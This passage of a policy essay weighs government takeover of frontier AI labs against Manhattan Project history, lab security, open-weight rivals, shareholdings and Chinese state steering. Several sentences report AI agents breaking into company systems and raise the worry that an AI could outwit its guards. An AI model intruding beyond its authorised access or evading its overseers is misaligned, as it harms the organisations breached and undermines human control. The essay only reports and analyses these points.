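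The interviews are anonymous, so outsiders can't check them, and they took place before April 2025, so the labs may have improved since. But Harris and Harris argue convincingly that labs might neglect security because strict security slows research. It means investigating employees' families and travel, monitoring their communications and sometimes inspecting their phones. A lab that did this alone would fall behind its competitors.

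The public incidents of 2026 also suggest weak defenses, although none is known to have exposed model weights. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty. That month, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk.

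A startup's agents could apparently get into a frontier lab's office systems within a day, so a foreign intelligence service could presumably do the same. Getting from there to the weights may be much harder, since labs store them separately. The lack of any confirmed theft in 2026 is only mildly reassuring, because the Army could also have reported no confirmed theft of the bomb's design in 1946, when Soviet spies had already obtained it.

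Rehman observes that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, whereas AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit the people guarding it. The plutonium at Los Alamos could not act on its own, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July.

The government's own security record is also mixed. Besides the wartime spies and the many break-ins at the Energy Department, it has lost the kind of file it would have to protect. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the National Security Agency, the government's specialist in breaking and protecting codes. Criminals and foreign states soon used one of the tools in attacks around the world, including the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools.

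Unlike a company, a state can clear employees using secret intelligence, warn a lab about a particular spy and run operations against the foreign agency that sent him. Harris and Harris consider such operations essential, because the specialists they interviewed did not believe that defenses alone could protect any site. Harris and Harris also describe an attack that would cost about $20,000 and could put a multibillion-dollar data center out of action for six months. A lab might then have to move its work to a less secure site, where the model weights would be easier to steal.

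The labs almost certainly need the government's help against foreign spies, but the government doesn't have to own them to provide it, just as it didn't have to own DuPont. Harris and Harris themselves want the National Security Agency to work directly with every frontier lab even if there is never a national project.

Very strict secrecy would also do harm. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study of early efforts to control the bomb is among the works Hatz reviews, argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's ability to think through its decisions and destroy the trust that countries need to cooperate.

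### Rivals who don't need to steal

Even perfect security would not give the United States the kind of monopoly it had in 1945, because other developers are close behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched OpenAI's most advanced public model at the time, o1, on many standard tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. As of December 2026, the leading open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the best closed models.

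Competitors catch up partly by using the leaders' own products. A developer can train its own model on a better model's answers, a method known as distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Labs can ban the practice and close suspicious accounts, but they can't keep answers secret from the customers who buy them.

According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord expects, based on the Manhattan Project's leaks, that even a lab as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals at a similar rate, so the leader would have very little time to work on safety before others caught up. Ord wrote this in 2022, before there was a large open-weight model industry, and the progress of those models strengthens his argument.

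A state monopoly at home would not restrict models published abroad. If the government took over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and closed their models to the public, many of their customers would probably turn to Chinese ones. AI Frontiers adds that if these slightly weaker models are good enough for most business, criminal and even military uses, taking over a few frontier companies would give the government control over little of what matters.

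There are two reasons to take a lead of a few months more seriously than this suggests. The labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, so comparing public models understates their lead. And if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lab three months ahead could end up much further ahead. The lead would still be less durable than the one that came from Hanford and Oak Ridge, because a single theft could end it.

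### The debate about the comparison

According to Gibbons, people have compared AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. It became common in 2023. Leading AI scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and the head of the United Nations proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Sam Altman suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

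Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups by subject: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, and safety regulation within a country. Most of the works acknowledge large differences between AI and nuclear technology, and many researchers reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses.

Hatz still finds the comparison worthwhile, because researchers can often use it without assuming the two technologies are alike. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rival AI powers might behave. They learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The history also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up control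 of the most powerful weapon in the world.

This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support a takeover. A warning can be useful even when the two cases differ, but predicting that the government can absorb the labs because it built the bomb requires the cases to be alike in the ways that mattered.

Most other defenders of the comparison also use it to make points that don't show whether the government would be good at running an AI lab. Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, prefers nuclear weapons to the Industrial Revolution as a model for AI because, like AI, they brought risks to whole societies and an early period of brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. Tallarita uses the comparison to explain why people build dangerous things. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from it that scientists have considerable influence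 and therefore a moral responsibility. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* accepts the parallel with the nuclear arms race and treats it as a reason not to race.

The critics disagree about what is wrong with the comparison. Tooze thinks it is too comforting, because everyone knows that the Manhattan Project succeeded and that the world survived the Cold War. Gibbons worries that it is misdirecting policy, and wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October 2026, LaRoche and Panda argue that countries should learn to govern AI at home before they attempt international rules, as they did with nuclear weapons. Tooze's complaint applies most directly to a government takeover of the labs, since people who propose a new Manhattan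 Project rarely mention Germany's failed nuclear program.

### Changing one condition at a time

A simple way to see which differences matter most is to imagine removing them separately.

| Change | What it would restore | What would still be different |
|---|---|---|
| Congress declares war on a major power | Public consent, a deadline and a government that buys much of what the labs make | Rivals could still copy or match the models |
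| One lab builds a model that nobody can match for several years | A monopoly worth guarding and a clear threshold | The country would be at peace, and the lab would have many private customers |
| Congress and the military agree on one precise goal | A finish line, and a single customer for that project | The rest of the lab's work would have other purposes |
| Model weights become impossible to steal | Much of the protection that huge plants gave the bomb | Rivals could still train models of their own |

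If a lab built a model that no rival could match for years, the government would be much more eager to take control. The objection about open-weight models would also no longer apply, at least for a while. But 2026 would then resemble 1946, when the United States already had the only atomic bombs and Congress created a monopoly to keep them, more than 1942, when the government organized the research without any such lead. An unmatched model would therefore strengthen the case for guarding what a lab had already built, but would do less to show that the government could run the research that came next.

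A declared war would restore the most of the 1940s conditions, because it would bring back several others at once. The military would order particular systems and test them in use, giving the labs clearer goals and one dominant customer. Congress could bring back the draft and authorize seizures, and many researchers who now refuse to work for the government would probably change their minds. Secrecy would still be a problem, since an enemy would try even harder to steal the model weights. A war against China could also cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan.

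An agreed goal would recreate less of the 1940s conditions than a war would, but a government could set one at any time. Britain's atomic bomb and the Moon landing both succeeded in peacetime with a clear goal and state funding. For AI, the goal might be a system that finds and repairs flaws in the software that runs the country's power grid. The government would be the natural customer, and engineers could measure whether the system worked. A goal that narrow would justify the government directing the people and computers a lab needed for the job, but would give it little reason to take over the rest of the company.

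## Control by contract, shareholding and oversight instead of ownership

A government could get most of what advocates of a takeover want without owning the labs. Contracts and regulation could improve the security of model weights, give officials early access to new models and let them block a dangerous release. But they would not pool the labs' chips or end the competition between labs, unless the government took so much control that it hardly mattered who owned them.

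During the war, OSRD chose the problems and funded the work, while universities and companies employed the staff. Current and proposed arrangements for AI divide these roles in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Who employs the staff | Who can stop a release | What stays outside state control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization | The labs, under growing pressure from officials | The labs | The labs, and sometimes officials in practice | Most research and commercial work |
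| National laboratory run by a contractor | The Energy Department | The contractor | The department, for that laboratory's models | Every private lab |
| Advance purchase | The government, for the product it orders | The companies | A regulator, if the law provides one | The rest of each company |
| Allied partnership | Mainly the US government | Private contractors | Mainly the US government | Smaller models |
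| Small shareholding without votes | The labs | The labs | The labs | Everything except some of the profits |
| Half the shares, with votes | A board that includes government directors | The labs | The board, if it votes on releases | Daily management |
| Chinese steering | The companies, within state plans | The companies | State regulators | Much of the research and product design |

### Soft nationalization

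People who expect soft nationalization argue that a takeover would be expensive, slow and open to legal challenge, and that officials can get what they need in smaller steps. They expect officials to respond to each worrying new model with the mildest measure that seems sufficient, and to take over a lab only as a last resort. Most of the available measures have a mild form and a strong one.

| Area | Mild form | Strong form |
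|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Labs report incidents | Inspectors work permanently inside each lab, as they do at American nuclear plants |
| Management | Officials advise executives | Officials choose directors or executives, as they did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Training | Labs announce large training runs | The government bans runs above a certain size |
| Customers | Labs check who their customers are | A federal agency sells all access to frontier models |
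| Research | An agency pays a lab for one system | The lab's team moves into a federal agency |

Under the strong forms, a lab would hardly be a private company. If a federal agency sold all access to Claude, Anthropic would in effect have one customer, like a wartime bomber plant. The mild forms are ordinary regulation. Airlines have to report accidents too, and that isn't usually called soft nationalization. A prediction that covers this whole range is hard to get wrong, so it is more useful to look at what the government has done so far.

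The Cairo Review predicts three stages before any formal takeover. The government would first use reports and tests to find out what the labs are doing. It would then set conditions on training runs, customers and releases. Finally, it would bring the labs into its own operations through classified projects, secure sites and a claim on some of their capacity.

In 2026 parts of all three stages happened at once. The June executive order set up early access to new models. Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026) reports that in July Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before going ahead with a release, but he did not specify them. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic had engineers working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations against China. The agency is part of the Defense Department,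 which was trying to cut Anthropic off at the time. The companies still chose nearly all their own work, so none of this amounts to absorbing a lab.

### A national laboratory run by a contractor

A contractor ran Los Alamos during the war, and the Energy Department still uses that arrangement at 16 of its 17 national laboratories. When the department replaces a contractor, most of the staff keep their jobs under a new employer, as they did at Los Alamos in 2018. The government can therefore remove the managers without losing the researchers, which would be much harder at a private lab.

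A national AI laboratory could train models for classified work, keep them on government computers and pay above the civil service scale. Its main problem would be a lack of computing power. Solstice, a supercomputer planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is supposed to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly 1 percent of the computing power that Berg and Ho thought a national project could gather. To match Anthropic's spending on compute, nearly $40 billion a year, Congress would have to increase the Energy Department's budget of about $50 billion by four fifths.

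The Genesis Mission is the closest existing program, but it is not a frontier lab. President Trump started it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories so that AI could speed up research. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In February 2026 it listed 26 problems in fields such as nuclear energy and the power grid. The order gave the department until late August to demonstrate the system on at least one problem.

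Genesis is a program for using AI in science, and it gives officials no say over which models the companies train next or when they release them. As with OSRD, the government picks the problems and private organizations contribute their expertise. But the program offers very little to advocates of a takeover, because the companies can leave and do their main work outside it.

### Buying results in advance

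Operation Warp Speed, which the first Trump administration announced on May 15, 2020, shows how much a government can achieve as a customer. To get Covid-19 vaccines sooner, the government backed several companies at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. In July it agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the vaccine's use. The FDA did so on December 11. The companies kept their staff, factories and patents, and the FDA could have refused any of the vaccines.

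The program was fast but fell well short of its target. Officials had hoped for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

The economist Sebastien Laye's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the government would set definitions and tests, coordinate computing power, protect the labs from spies and pay for a few risky projects. The goal would be an AI that automates machine learning research and fits ten years of progress into one. Laye was certain that this would take only a year with the right coordination, but the government did not try it, so his prediction is untested.

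Operation Warp Speed took on financial risk so that vaccine makers would start mass production before trial results were in. They would normally wait, because they could lose the money if the vaccine failed. AI labs mostly don't have this problem, since they already commit hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers before they know how good the next model will be, so paying them to hurry would add little.

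An advance purchase makes more sense for work the labs neglect. For example, the government could promise $1 billion to the first lab that keeps its model weights safe through six months of attacks by National Security Agency hackers. The labs would decide how to protect the weights, and the agency could tell whether they had succeeded. This would address the security argument for a takeover more directly than buying the labs would.

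### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. His model is the program that developed the F-35 fighter, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied countries share the cost. The countries that contribute most get more of the technology and earlier deliveries. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for going over budget and running late.

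The partnership would start by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and building a single large computing site, probably in the United States. It would train one frontier model there as a pilot. If the pilot went well, the members would pay for a larger site and a larger model every year or two. They would share each model with approved users in the member countries, online or by sending the weights to licensed companies or agencies.

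Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, then release them to other buyers a generation later. Labs outside the partnership would always be behind. The effect would be close to a state monopoly, although nobody would have to nationalize a company or ban private labs from training frontier models.

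The US government would make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, and their control of much of the chip supply would give them some leverage. Belfield argues that this would make a reckless decision less likely, and that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a project with so many members. He ranks the partnership above both a purely American project and private companies on safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, offered as a contribution to a debate.

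The argument about cost is weaker now. Belfield expected frontier computing to become so expensive that a company would have to risk its survival to pay for it, which would make governments attractive partners. The largest technology companies have since shown that they can pay for it themselves. They may still want help with power supplies and security, but they have less need for money from the Dutch or Canadian governments.

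Allies would also have reason to doubt American promises. Britain gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that the two countries would keep cooperating after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of that cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb. An ally that handed over its best AI researchers would want a treaty guaranteeing its share of the results.

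### What a shareholding would control

In August 2025 the Trump administration took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains that the administration used money left over from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidized American chipmaking, so Congress did not have to approve new spending. The stake gave the government very little say over the company, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

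A much smaller holding can bring more power, because the rights attached to the shares matter more than how many the government owns. The administration's single "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets the president veto certain plant closures and any move of production abroad. A Chinese state fund got one of three board seats at ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary with a 1 percent stake.

OpenAI has proposed something closer to the Intel model. In the spring of 2026 it suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. In July it discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company and having every other leading American lab do the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The idea was modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents an annual dividend.

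Stakes of 5 percent in OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth about $137 billion at the companies' November valuations. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, every American would get only about $20. Investors told Axios that the idea looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favor with the administration, which was then deciding when OpenAI could release its best models widely.

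On June 5 Trump told reporters that the public could become a partner in the AI companies and that "it would be a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Earlier that day his former AI adviser David Sacks had warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". The administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies. One route under discussion was to exchange federal funding for shares, according to the Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*. That worked with Intel because Congress had already set aside money for chipmakers, but Axios expects that a deal with the AI labs would need a new law.

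Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 18 goes much further. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones for the government, which would then own half the company. An existing 10 percent stake would shrink to 5 percent. The company would receive no money for the new shares, so each old share should lose about half its value.

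Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The arithmetic is right, since paying out 5 percent of $7 trillion each year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But half of OpenAI and Anthropic would have been worth only about $1.4 trillion in November. Most of the fund would have to come from other businesses, such as data center operators and the AI divisions of large technology companies. Those technology companies would have to separate their AI divisions from the rest of their business.

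It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the companies to pay dividends. He acknowledged that many of them make no profit.

Unlike OpenAI, Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article published before the bill, he promised the public enough votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. Seven commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and send representatives to each board. The representatives would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when this cost the company money, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

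Even this would not let the government run the labs. A shareholder with exactly half the votes can block a proposal but needs at least one more vote to pass one. Boards rarely vote on individual training runs or releases. The government's directors would first have to get the company to bring such decisions to the board, and the private directors could block that change. Employees would still take orders from the chief executive.

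The American Action Forum worries that putting government directors with the same goals on the boards of competing companies could lead those companies to coordinate. The bill forbids such coordination, but the ban would be hard to enforce. For someone worried about a race between labs, some coordination would be the bill's main benefit, because one commission could press every lab to slow down at once.

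The dividend would work against that. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, so the government would gain from helping the company grow. Every voter would also gain under Sanders's plan. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016, became deeply unpopular and dropped out of his next election. A commissioner who wanted to halt training for six months would face similar anger nationwide. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. But public safety would probably benefit more from a fund that depended less on AI companies.

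By early December 2026 the bill had not passed, and the labs had apparently not handed over any shares. The bill could face constitutional challenges, according to an August congressional report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Governments must compensate owners when they take property but not when they collect a tax, and shareholders would surely argue that a levy of half a company is a taking. Republicans lose control of Congress in January 2027, which removes one obstacle, but Trump would still have to sign the bill, and he has talked only about voluntary stakes.

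### How China steers its labs

China's leading AI companies are mostly private, but the state has a clearer say over what they release than the US government has over American companies' releases. A company has to register a chatbot with regulators before offering it to the public, so officials can stop a release by refusing to register it. State-owned companies also build large computing centers and buy AI services, which gives private labs a reason to follow official plans.

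The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas American labs supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. By that measure, American labs are closer to their government than Chinese labs are. But Chinese labs have much less freedom to refuse. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court and win part of its case, which no Chinese lab could expect to do.

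The state also restricts some researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, reportedly because they feared that travelers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. The Information reported soon afterward that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such rules keep people in the country without making them government employees, but they could discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home.

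According to The Cairo Review, Beijing has held back from taking over its labs because it needs their engineers, customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind however much computing power the state gave it. China would probably take tougher measures if an important lab resisted official guidance, if a war over Taiwan began, or if an American lab made a dangerous breakthrough. Even then, it would most likely start with stricter licensing and direct instructions.

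The results so far are consistent with this view but don't prove it. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so steering has not ruined their work. They still trail the best American models, but American limits on chip exports and state control could explain that equally well, and nobody knows how these companies would have done with less state control.

### Pressure without accountability

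When officials influence a lab informally, the public cannot easily tell who made a decision. That was true of both the restriction on Fable 5 and the "many changes" at OpenAI. If a model did serious harm after informal talks, the company and officials could each blame the other for its release. A takeover authorized by Congress would at least make one government agency responsible.

The government's shareholdings have a similar problem. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) compares them with the bank rescue fund of 2008, which had a special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits. The current shareholdings have none of these. Even with those safeguards, the rescue fund's inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what the banks did with the money.

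Defenders of partial control usually argue that it is easier to undo than ownership. Contracts expire, and a new president can cancel a predecessor's order, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rules for AI developers. The government took about 61 percent of General Motors in 2009, mostly left its managers to run it, and sold the last shares in December 2013 at a total loss of more than $10 billion. Partial control also leaves other checks in place, because a private lab can sue the government and its staff can move to a competitor.

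Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are less encouraging precedents. The government took control of both in September 2008 as a temporary measure, while private investors kept some of the shares, and it still had control at the start of 2026. From 2012 it took nearly all of the two companies' profits for several years, which gave it a good reason to keep control. General Motors never brought the government that kind of income. A fund that paid voters a yearly dividend from AI companies would probably be even harder to give up, and under Sanders's bill the fund could not sell its shares.
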